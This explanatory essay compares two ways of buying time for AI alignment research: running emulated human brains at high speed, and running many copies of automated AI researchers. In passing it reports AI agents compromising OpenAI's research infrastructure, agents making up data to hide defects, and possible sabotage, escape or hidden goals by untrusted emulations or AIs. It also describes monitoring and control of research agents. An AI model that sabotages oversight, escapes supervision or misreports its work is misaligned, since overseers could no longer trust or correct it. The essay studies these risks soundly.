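# Faster minds or more copies: two sources of extra time for AI alignment research

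## Two ways a digital researcher can add time

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Many alignment researchers think they must finish before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to do great harm if it pursues something else. Two proposals for meeting this deadline rely on researchers that run on computers. The older one would copy human brains into software and run the copies much faster than people think. The newer one would run many instances of an AI model side by side, each doing a researcher's work. Either approach could produce far more research per year than human staff could, but whether speed or numbers would help more depends on the job.

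### Why the work has a deadline

In most sciences, people can be wrong for a while without serious consequences. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled. The mistake lasted for decades, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it.

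Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment has no safe way of correcting itself like this. Researchers cannot place a powerful system where it could cause serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests. If they wrongly conclude that the system is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error, which could be catastrophic. Researchers therefore need enough time before deployment to get the work right.

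How much time alignment researchers will have depends on how fast AI improves. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems help build more capable ones. In the second, safe access to capable systems makes people better at handling the next generation safely. He worries most about the case where the first loop runs on large amounts of fast AI labour while the second still depends on slow, scarce human researchers. Unless developers hold back considerably, he thinks those researchers will probably not have enough time.

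Carlsmith allows that the problem might be easy enough for a small amount of human labour, that powerful AI might be a long way off, or that governments and companies might agree on a long pause. In any of these cases, human researchers might manage without either proposal. The proposals are for the remaining case, where there is a lot of work and little time to do it.

That date falls in calendar time, the ordinary time in which rival developers also work. A digital researcher can fit in more work before the date arrives, but does not postpone it.

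### The two kinds of researcher

A whole brain emulation, or emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes a copy exact enough to have the original's behaviour, goals and voice. An emulation must meet a higher standard than a simulation that only produces similar behaviour. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists want to recreate the underlying neural system, so that the copy's behaviour has the same causes as the original's.

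Nobody can yet do this for a human being, and the Allen Institute estimates that it is a few decades away. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism as of 2026. BAAIWorm reproduces the worm's basic movements, but it cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm.

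De novo AI is AI that developers design or train from scratch, without copying a brain, as with today's language models. An automated alignment researcher is a de novo AI agent that proposes alignment ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human help. Early versions already exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of nine such agents at the AI company Anthropic. Each agent worked in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and shared findings and code with the others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents work at the same time on one known fault in a model's behaviour, for up to 48 hours.

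These agents work on narrow problems with a score to improve. Carlsmith describes automating alignment research much more broadly, as AI labour safely performing all the cognitive tasks involved, at or above the level of the top human experts. The newer proposal depends on agents of roughly that standard, which are as hypothetical as the emulation.

### Counting the time

A mind's speed factor is how many times faster than a human it thinks. Subjective time is the time the mind experiences, which equals calendar time multiplied by the speed factor. At a speed factor of 100, a mind experiences 100 years in one calendar year. For an AI agent, subjective time can mean how long a person would take to do the steps the agent does one after another, so the term need not imply consciousness.

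The speed factor applies only to thinking. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, each run of further training on a model took up to two hours. A researcher with a speed factor of 1,000 would still wait two hours for the longest runs, and would experience that wait as about 83 days.

Parallel copies are instances of the same mind or model working at the same time. To compare copies with speed one needs a common unit, and the usual one is the researcher-year, the work that one human-speed researcher does in a year. If *N* researchers of equal skill each run at speed factor *s* for *T* calendar years, then

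total researcher-years = *N* × *s* × *T*.

The dispute between the two proposals starts from the product of speed and number of minds. One mind at 1,000 times human speed supplies 1,000 researcher-years in a calendar year, as do 1,000 minds at human speed or any mixture in which the two factors multiply to 1,000.

| Arrangement, over one calendar year | Minds | Speed factor | Time each mind lives through | Total |
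|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast mind | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1,000 researcher-years |
| A small, fairly fast team | 50 | 20 | 20 years | 1,000 researcher-years |
| Many copies at human speed | 1,000 | 1 | 1 year | 1,000 researcher-years |

The last column is the same in every row, but the second-to-last varies by a factor of 1,000. The second-to-last column is *s* × *T*, which does not depend on the number of minds. A figure in researcher-years leaves this quantity out, so a reader who has only the total cannot tell whether one person had a thousand years to think or a thousand people had one year each.

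The two arrangements also differ little in computing cost. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, since it still has only one brain's contents to store. By that rule, one emulation at 1,000x would need roughly as much computing power as 1,000 emulations at 1x, but only as much memory as one of them.

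The rule cannot hold at every speed. All the processors that share an emulation have to finish one small step of the brain's activity before any of them can start the next, and at high speeds they don't have enough time to finish each step. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* roughly estimates that emulations on present hardware could reach about five times human speed. The figure of 1,000 is therefore assumed to keep the arithmetic simple, and the comparison works the same way with 5 and 5.

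### Equal totals, different finishing dates

Software managers faced a version of this problem when they estimated jobs in man-months, the number of workers multiplied by the number of months, and tried to rescue late projects by adding workers. Brooks objected in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a project's cost varies with this product, but its progress does not. He wrote that men and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide the task and don't need to communicate, as when reaping wheat. Other tasks can't be divided among workers, such as pregnancy, which takes nine months regardless of the number of women.

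If a field of wheat would take one reaper 1,000 days, then 1,000 reapers could clear it in a day, and so could one reaper working 1,000 times as fast. In contrast, 1,000 women at ordinary speed would still each need nine months to have a baby, while one pregnancy that somehow ran 1,000 times as fast would be over in about six and a half hours. The totals match in both cases, but the finishing dates for the pregnancy are about nine months apart.

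The jobs differ in their dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Brooks drew the practical rule that a project's sequential steps determine how many months it takes, and the number of independent subtasks determines how many people it can use. A manager can therefore make a workable schedule with fewer people and more months, but not with more people and fewer months. For digital researchers, the rule means that a fast mind can do the separate parts of a job one after another, but copies cannot do successive steps at the same time.

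Research includes both kinds of job, often in the same project. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. They have to find a possible improvement, implement it and test it, and they will probably repeat this several times before the factory gets better. He writes that no number of extra engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, the successive rounds still take time, however many engineers there are.

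The nine agents of Wen and colleagues illustrate the same distinction on a small scale. Together they did 800 hours of research in five calendar days, an average of about 89 hours each. One agent of the same speed, working day and night, would have needed 33 days. The agents could read each other's findings, so one could continue another's line of thought, but no line of thought could run for longer than five days at the speed the agents worked. Using nine agents saved four weeks only to the extent that the problem had parts, or rival approaches, that they could pursue at the same time.

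It is unclear how much of alignment research can be divided among many workers, like a harvest, and how much has to happen in sequence, like a pregnancy. Comparing the proposals requires some idea of which kinds of alignment work would gain as much from 1,000 researcher-years of extra copies as from 1,000 researcher-years of extra speed, but there is little measurement to go on. Trammell, writing about AI research in general, calls the limit on useful parallel work an important empirical question that people have barely studied.

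### Neither proposal is a pure type

The distinction between speed and numbers doesn't match cleanly the one between emulations and AI agents. An emulation is software, so anyone who has one and enough hardware can copy it. Salamon lists copying and serial speed-up, her term for running one mind faster, as separate reasons to expect rapid change from digital intelligence. Her earlier abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, describes emulations running both at high speed and in multiple copies. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) likewise expects that with abundant computing power emulations could multiply extremely rapidly as well as think faster than humans.

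AI agents already work faster than people at some tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares agents with human workers on the same jobs in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and reports that the agents delivered results 88.3% faster. If that means they took 88.3% less time, they were about 8.5 times as fast. But their work was also worse, and they often hid its defects by making up data, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast an agent does research of a given quality.

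Plans for automated alignment research often count on both sources at once. The forum post *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* imagines a cautious group of developers that stops making its AI more capable and uses all its computers for alignment research. It assumes that 100 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work. The author admits to having more or less made up this number. The 100 tokens come as ten parallel streams of ten, and each stream runs at 50 tokens a second, so one simulated researcher does five seconds of human work every second. Computers also run 24 hours a day while people work eight, which raises the speed factor from 5 to 15.

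The group's computers could produce about 20 million tokens a second, from which the post concludes that each calendar month would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. But the post also assumes that a simulated researcher uses 500 tokens a second, which would allow 40,000 researchers, so its count looks too low. With either count, the plan gets a factor of 15 from speed and a factor in the tens of thousands from copies.

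## The emulation argument: a lead multiplied by speed

Salamon and Shulman's case for emulations begins with an arms race, in which developers who fear that a rival will build powerful AI first have a reason to neglect safety. In her talk, Salamon imagines that one project has a four-year lead, as the United States had over the next country in building an atomic bomb. If that project develops emulations first and has enough hardware to run them at 1,000 times human speed, its lead becomes 4,000 years in which to design safety measures.

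A lead of *L* calendar years at speed factor *s* gives a project *L* × *s* subjective years before its nearest rival catches up. Salamon mentions speeds of both 100 and 1,000. At 100x, the four-year lead would become 400 subjective years.

Her earlier abstract gives three further reasons to expect emulations to help. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so a project could choose carefully whom to copy and design institutions that give the copies reasons to behave well. Fast, numerous emulations could more easily monitor later AI systems that are less like people. Fast emulations would also have a lot of thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour AI designs based on deep understanding over designs that need huge amounts of hardware. Salamon also reports an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where the vast majority of workshop participants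 thought emulation would be a safer way to reach general AI. The poll shows little more than that the idea was popular with people who attend such workshops.

She draws a modest conclusion: emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, and speeding it up is at least worth investigating. For the 4,000 years to be real and useful, five things have to be true:

1. Someone builds a working emulation before anyone builds dangerous de novo AI.
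2. The hardware lets it run much faster than a person.
3. The leading project stays ahead for the whole period.
4. The emulations keep human motives, and stay sane, over long stretches of subjective time.
5. They spend the time on safety and do not simply build AI sooner.

### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the same argument with a shorter lead and faster minds. His leading project is six months ahead and its emulations run at 100,000x, so they can work on controlling AI for 50,000 subjective years before they face competition. Given enough hardware, they could also make many copies of themselves to work on separate subproblems. If the project used its six months to become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single authority that no rival can challenge, it could give its researchers as much time as they liked.

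But people would still have to deal with AI after developing emulations. Bostrom thinks mature AI would be more powerful than emulations and would make them obsolete, except as a way to preserve individual people. Developing emulations first therefore means going through two dangerous transitions, one when emulations arrive and another when de novo AI does, while developing AI first might mean going through only one.

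Suppose that *a* is the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, *e* is the risk when emulations arrive, and *b* is the risk from AI in a world that has survived the arrival of emulations. Emulation first is the safer order only if

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b* < *a*.

In an invented example, AI by itself carries a 30% risk, and the emulations' work would cut that to 10%. Developing emulations first is then safer as long as emulations themselves carry a risk below about 22%. If AI by itself carries only a 10% risk and the emulations' work would halve it, their own risk must be below about 5%. So the plan appeals mainly to people who expect AI to go badly without it. Bostrom thinks emulations would probably make the AI transition safer, but he finds the total risk very unclear. He likewise recommends the emulation path only to those who are quite pessimistic about people managing AI directly.

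The arrival of emulations could also be sudden. Some people expect it to be gentler than the arrival of AI, because emulations would use computing power less efficiently and would surpass people only in speed and numbers, but Bostrom finds this uncertain. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book, mentions an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation.

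### Whether emulation can come first

Salamon was least certain about this. An emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She pointed out that progress in all three also helps people build AI that resembles a brain. Bostrom calls such systems neuromorphic AI and considers them especially unsafe, because their builders could imitate parts of the brain without understanding them and the result would not have human motives by default. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes a passage from his book in which he thinks AI is fairly likely to arrive first because of this shared progress, even if emulation research moves quickly.

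The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes this worry further. It argues that neuroscientists will approach a complete emulation in stages, and that AI developers will be able to use whatever they learn along the way. A project that gets most of the way and stalls would then have sped up AI without producing any emulated researchers to make it safe. One reply mostly agrees but defends some work on connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring.

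Timelines have also become less favorable to emulation. In 2014 Bostrom was confident that it was at least 15 or 20 years away. Participants in the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* discussed whether researchers could speed it up enough to matter for AI safety. According to the workshop's report, the strategy can work only if general AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly accelerate emulation, and that effort would not create other dangers. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome told the workshop that uploading a human brain within five years was possible, and that scanning one would take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple of Oxford presented a plan for a scenario in which powerful AI was ten years away.

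Later estimates are much less hopeful. Max Schons, who wrote Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives optimistic estimates of the 2030s and about $1 billion for the first convincing mouse emulation, and the late 2040s and tens of billions for the first human one. He allows for a further 20 to 50 years in the human case. The field is also tiny, with fewer than 500 people working on emulation worldwide, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

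The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses Schons's dates and compares them with the author's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do cognitive work in general about as well as people. The author expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, so the two periods hardly overlap. The essay also estimates that the microscope parts for a one-year scan of a human brain would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, at least ten times McIntyre's figure for the whole scan. When the essay appeared, two of McIntyre's five years were left and nobody had mapped a complete mouse brain.

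AGI might help to finish developing brain emulation, but the author doubts that it could do so within months. Researchers would have to grow neurons for one to three months before they could experiment on each batch, then test the method on a mouse, and then prepare and scan a human brain. These steps depend on one another, and even with excellent AI help they would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year.

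Emulation could still arrive in time if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI and kept it stopped. The author guesses that there is a 10% chance emulations would be useful and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would allow such a moratorium, which makes a combined chance of 1%. Salamon and Shulman hoped that emulation would give a safety-minded project more time, but on current forecasts emulation would arrive too late unless governments delayed more powerful AI.

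### How fast an emulation could run

The 2026 essay's speed limit of about 5x comes from the small steps that an emulation's processors must finish together. Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time, so at 5x it has to fit into 20 microseconds. The author estimates that calculating what the neurons do takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves the rest for sending signals between chips. At 10x, each step would have only 10 microseconds, too few for the calculation. Beyond 100x, each step would have less than one microsecond, about the time a signal needs to cross the network and return, so adding chips would not help.

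| Lead over the nearest rival | At 5x | At 100x | At 1,000x | At 100,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| Four years | 20 years | 400 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |

At a 5x speedup, Salamon's 4,000 years become 20, while rivals would have had only four. A good research group can do a great deal in 20 years, but this is an ordinary scientific head start, and nobody would expect it to settle every open problem in a young field.

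Emulation would also be expensive. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, one emulation would occupy the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, mostly because its synapses take up so much memory. Renting them at current prices would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a middle estimate of $40,000. At the middle estimate, running one emulation for four years would cost about $1.4 billion, or $70 million for each of its 20 subjective years. A team of 50 would cost about $70 billion and use a million chips, 2.5% of the paper's projected world stock for the end of 2026. An hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid human expert's.

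In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects emulations, which he calls ems, to run much faster, typically at 1,000x on purpose-built hardware, and he thinks speeds up to a million times human are possible at a proportional cost. The 5x figure instead applies to chips and networks that exist now, which would be long out of date if the first emulation arrived in the late 2040s, but nobody has built Hanson's hardware. The 2026 essay mentions a 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. Its neurons were simplified, and it ran on 14,000 processors at about 1/120 of real time, which is 600 times slower than even the 5x estimate.

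The essay's figures are rough. Its author drafted it with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations. One reader replied that the essay is correct and important, but didn't discuss the numbers. The 5x estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for current kinds of hardware, but a weak basis for predicting what hardware could do in 20 years.

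### Whether the leader keeps the lead

Salamon's four-year lead is the gap between two projects trying to build emulations. Her argument depends on the time between the leader's first emulation and anyone else's dangerous AI, which could be much shorter. A rival four years behind in neuroscience might be one year from building de novo AI, which would leave the leader only one year to multiply by the emulations' speed.

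Theft could end the lead even sooner. A thief who copied an emulation could run it immediately with enough suitable chips, whereas a country that stole the plans for an atomic bomb still had to produce the material to make one. Hanson expects most emulations to live in fear of being stolen. The leader could lower this risk by isolating its emulations, but their safety work would then have to reach the outside world through a few trusted people.

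Bostrom's singleton would solve the problem by leaving no rivals, but people would have to trust the leading project and its emulations with control of the world. Salamon counts totalitarianism among the outcomes a world could get stuck in, and warns that a clan of copies of one person might take power by economic means or by hacking.

### Whether emulations stay human and sane

The plan appeals mainly because an emulation starts with human values, so nobody has to work out how to give them to a machine. But Bostrom argues that capturing a person's motives may require a more accurate emulation than capturing their skills. He adds that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that even an exceptionally virtuous person might change after waking up as software with a greatly enhanced mind and a chance to rule the world. He grants only that an emulation would be more likely than an AI built from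 scratch to want the kinds of things people want.

Accuracy is hardest to achieve over long periods. A scan can record which neurons connect to which, but learning changes those connections, and neuroscientists do not know all the rules that govern the changes. Most existing simulations leave out long-term learning and keep the connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would still think coherently but would drift away from the original person, as someone might after years on a drug that affected mood and memory. If engineers used machine learning to fill in the unknown rules, the emulation might work better and still become less like the person.

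A few subjective days of testing would not reveal slow drift. To learn how a mind holds up over 20 subjective years at 5x speed, researchers would have to run it for four calendar years, the whole lead. Faster hardware would not help if the project wanted to use all the extra subjective years it provided, because testing a mind over that longer span would take just as long.

Even a perfect copy might become less useful over time. Hanson argues that minds become less flexible as they adapt to their circumstances, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he estimates that a useful career lasts perhaps one subjective century. On that estimate, 4,000 subjective years would take 40 successive careers, with each generation learning the subject from the last. Salamon suggests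 saving a copy of a researcher at peak productivity and restarting from it when needed. The restarted researcher would be fresh but would remember nothing learned since the save.

Long subjective periods also leave more time for conflict between emulations and people. A critique of Hanson's book at Econlib (2016) argues that if emulations are psychologically human, a small risk of conflict in each of their generations becomes a very large one over a single human generation. In 4,000 subjective years there are 160 generations of 25 years. A 1% chance of serious conflict in each would give a cumulative chance of about 80%, and a 0.1% chance would give about 15%. These calculations treat the generations as independent, but according to the critique, the danger would grow as emulations came to see themselves as a separate people.

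At 5x, ageing and generational conflict would matter much less, because 20 years is less than one generation and fits within one career. Errors in the learning rules would still be a concern, because 20 years is a long time to run a slightly inaccurate brain emulation.

Bostrom proposes a way to catch some of these changes when a project tries to make its emulations smarter. The project would give each enhancement to a few emulations first, and a panel of unenhanced emulations would study the results before any others received it. He admits that the panel could validate its tests only on minds no more capable than the existing ones, and that the enhanced emulations might hide what they wanted. Small steps and long trials would make the method safer, but they would also use up the project's lead.

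### Whether the time goes to safety

Salamon raises the strongest objection to her own argument. If human researchers can design AGI, she says, simulated humans can design it faster. A world with emulations would therefore soon develop AGI, unless people found a stable way to stop the research.

Suppose that at human speed it would take 30 years to learn how to make AI safe and 20 years to build it. The AI would then arrive ten years too early. If emulations did both jobs at 1,000x, building the AI would take about seven days and learning to make it safe would take about eleven, so the AI would still arrive first. Speeding up both jobs by the same factor doesn't change which finishes first. The extra subjective years help only if safety research gains more from them than AI development does.

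During its lead, a project with the only fast minds in the world could have them work on safety and forbid them to build AI. Before the lead ended, it would also have to use what they learned, either by building a safe AI itself or by persuading its rivals to adopt the same methods. Otherwise, once the rivals had emulations of their own, they could build an unsafe AI in a week.

Another possibility is that AI development depends more on computers than safety research does. Computers would seem slow to fast minds, and Salamon's abstract suggests that emulations would therefore turn to theory. If ten of the 20 years of AI development were spent waiting for programs to run, emulations would still need more than ten years to develop the AI, while purely theoretical safety research would take them eleven days. This difference shrinks the more safety research needs experiments on the same computers,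 so the argument depends heavily on the disputed claim that safety research mainly needs long thought.

Hanson has estimated how long emulations would take to build de novo AI. Critics had told him that AI would follow emulations within hours, which would make an era of emulations too short to be worth studying. In one version of their argument, a million researchers replace the thousand now working on AI, and each is 100 times as good as today's average and a million times as fast. Progress speeds up 100 billion times, so three centuries of work take a tenth of a second.

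Hanson's *Researcher Returns Diminish* rejects this. A million emulations at that speed would cost at least as much to run as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. He also argues that most innovation comes from outside formal research, and that adding researchers or speeding them up produces much less than a proportional gain.

Hanson bases his own estimate on the rate of past progress. At that rate, he thought, AI would need two to four more centuries to match people in a typical subfield. The world economy doubles about every 15 years, so three centuries would contain 20 doublings. If emulations arrived halfway through that time, ten doublings would remain, and an emulation economy that doubled every month would finish them in ten months. He expects typical emulations to fit a century-long career into each doubling, so those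 ten months would contain ten subjective centuries. His book gives a similar length for this period, a year or two, and he has kept to it since. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him saying that another transition might plausibly follow the arrival of an AI economy within a year or two.

That would be a long time for alignment research, but only if AI would otherwise have been centuries away. Expectations have changed since Hanson's post. A commenter there says it has aged badly, and the 2026 essay forecasts AGI in five to ten years. If emulations appeared when AI needed only five more years of progress at the old rate, Hanson's method would give an era of a third of a doubling, which is about ten days, or 33 subjective years for a typical emulation. His doubts about faster researchers also apply to safety. If doubling the speed of AI researchers adds much less than double the progress, there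 is no obvious reason to expect alignment researchers to do better.

### Help from emulations that nobody trusts

Engineers might get emulations to do useful work long before they could copy a person faithfully. Shulman expected in 2012 that early emulations might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage, whom their makers had altered bit by bit to perform better. A company or state that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to a competitor that didn't. The longer it waited, the more likely it would be that someone put untrustworthy emulations to wide use.

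He therefore asked whether the untrustworthy emulations could help shorten the wait by working on better ones. Faithful emulations of a development team could do the team's work about 100 times faster on hardware 100 times better, apart from delays while other programs ran. Untrusted ones would need human supervisors to stop them from escaping or sabotaging the project, and waiting for the supervisors would slow them down. Shulman argued that the gain could still be large. If supervision cut a speedup of 100x to 20x, a year's work would take 18 days instead of four, a small loss compared with the 11 months saved.

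At a top speed of 5x, there would be much less time to spare for supervision. Some of the remaining work would also be biological, and neurons that take months to mature in a dish would still take months with emulations running the laboratory. Sabotage could be hard to notice because the untrusted emulations would be helping to build a mind whose motives the supervisors could not read directly. The supervisors could no longer rely on their workers being human, and would have to check the work as carefully as a de novo AI's.

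## The automated-researcher argument: a workforce multiplied by copying

The newer proposal relies on workers that are not human. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, set it out in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He wrote that people might never solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but that they might not have to. In business, a minimal viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that is worth releasing. Leike's alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

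Leike thought alignment research was short of people, because he and his colleagues had more promising projects than researchers. An AI researcher would let an organisation turn computing power, and therefore money, into progress. The AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since machines can work much faster and try more things in parallel. Leike also found it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with a good one. He asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of 1,000,000.

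Reading those million ideas at ten minutes each would take one person about 83 working years, so a plan on that scale also needs AI to help judge them. Leike allows for this help, and adds that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with trusted AI assistance, they will also fail to adopt the good proposals that humans make.

### From Superalignment to Carlsmith

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. The team had four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work.

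Leike explained the expected gain in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, he said, could multiply research output by 10, 100 or 1,000. The upper limit follows from simple arithmetic. If people still do a share *h* of the original work, and the machines do the rest without making anyone wait, then

greatest possible gain in output = 1 / *h*.

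If people still do 5% of the work, the speedup is limited to 20x. At 1% the limit is 100x, and at 0.1% it is 1,000x. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

The Superalignment programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and he soon joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of work. OpenAI still aims to automate research. *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher, eight months after Superalignment's deadline, and notes that such a system could also do alignment research.

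Carlsmith adopted Leike's term in 2025 but used it for full automation at expert level, a higher standard than Leike's, which only requires a system to speed up the research. The difference matters because, by the arithmetic above, adding computers cannot increase research output without limit if people still have to do one essential task. Carlsmith would begin with empirical work, where results are easier to check. He worries that people will be unable to evaluate the rest of the research, or that the AIs will sabotage it.

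For copies of an AI researcher to finish the job in time, five things have to be true:

1. AI agents do the relevant tasks about as well as human experts.
2. Copies are cheap.
3. The work divides among them.
4. People can trust the results or check them.
5. The labour reaches alignment before capability research, the work of making AI more powerful, produces the next system.

Two of the argument's premises, that the work can be divided and that someone can check it, depend on the kind of alignment research. The other three depend mostly on AI agents in general and on the companies that run them. In 2026 those companies began to publish figures, nearly all of them self-reported.

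### Workers with trained values

Salamon and Shulman's plan needed brain emulation to arrive before dangerous AI, which now seems unlikely. Leike's plan needs no separate technology, because the AI that creates the danger also does the alignment research. But it loses the head start that early emulation would have given researchers, since agents that can do alignment research will probably arrive at about the same time as agents that can build stronger AI.

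The plan also gives up the main attraction of emulations, which is that they would start with a person's values. An AI agent's values come from its training, and alignment researchers do not yet know how to make training reliable, so they would be relying on a partial solution to alignment to find the rest. Leike responds by asking less of the first system. It doesn't need access to the open internet, and it can withhold some of what it knows as long as it sometimes provides something helpful. But the easier present systems are to align, the less researchers can learn from them about aligning later ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's more recent view that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

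Companies already treat their AI agents as workers who need supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a September 2026 post in which Anthropic reported that it screens every action its research agents take, usually within seconds and before the action happens. In August the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the screening blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Anthropic therefore relies on other software for almost all of the supervision. These numbers don't measure how well aligned the agents are, since a monitor can block harmless actions and miss harmful ones.

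OpenAI had a more serious problem in July 2026, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Shulman expected supervision to slow untrusted emulations in the same way.

Keeping a single mind sane for centuries is less of a worry with automated researchers than in the emulation plan, because a developer can start every task with a fresh copy of the same agent. Like Salamon's restarted researchers, the fresh copy remembers only what someone has written down for it.

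### Whether agents match the experts

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research, which results to pursue and whether to release a model.

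The agents need a lot of help even with shorter tasks. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its success rates probably describe work that is easier to grade. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research activity and found that every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total.

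Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

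Anthropic compiled this index itself from internal messages and documents. If Claude had done 26% of the work in no time and given no help with the rest, output could have risen by at most 35%. Claude does help with most of the rest, so the real limit is higher, but the share of work it does is a poor measure of how much faster the whole project goes.

Agents have also become better at work that needs judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark for reproducing the results of research papers, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark's range fifteen months later. According to gentic.news, the same report also compares the next steps chosen by a human and by Anthropic's best model in research sessions. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the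 next step in a session is still much easier than choosing a problem to work on for two years.

An outside assessment followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which staff used largely as a research assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that, in METR's view, AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions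 to training a model.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to their models.

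All of these figures describe AI research in general. Leike wrote in 2022 that people doing empirical alignment research spend their time in much the same way as those doing other machine learning research, so agents that can write code and run experiments for one should be able to do so for the other. Anthropic's trials of automated alignment researchers are consistent with this, but they used problems where results could be scored. So in late 2026 the first premise holds for many well-defined tasks under human direction, but not yet by Carlsmith's standard, which would also require the agents to run the research programme.

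### What a copy costs

The second premise is much better supported. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By the estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the same number of emulations would need about 600 million high-end AI chips, 15 times the projected world stock.

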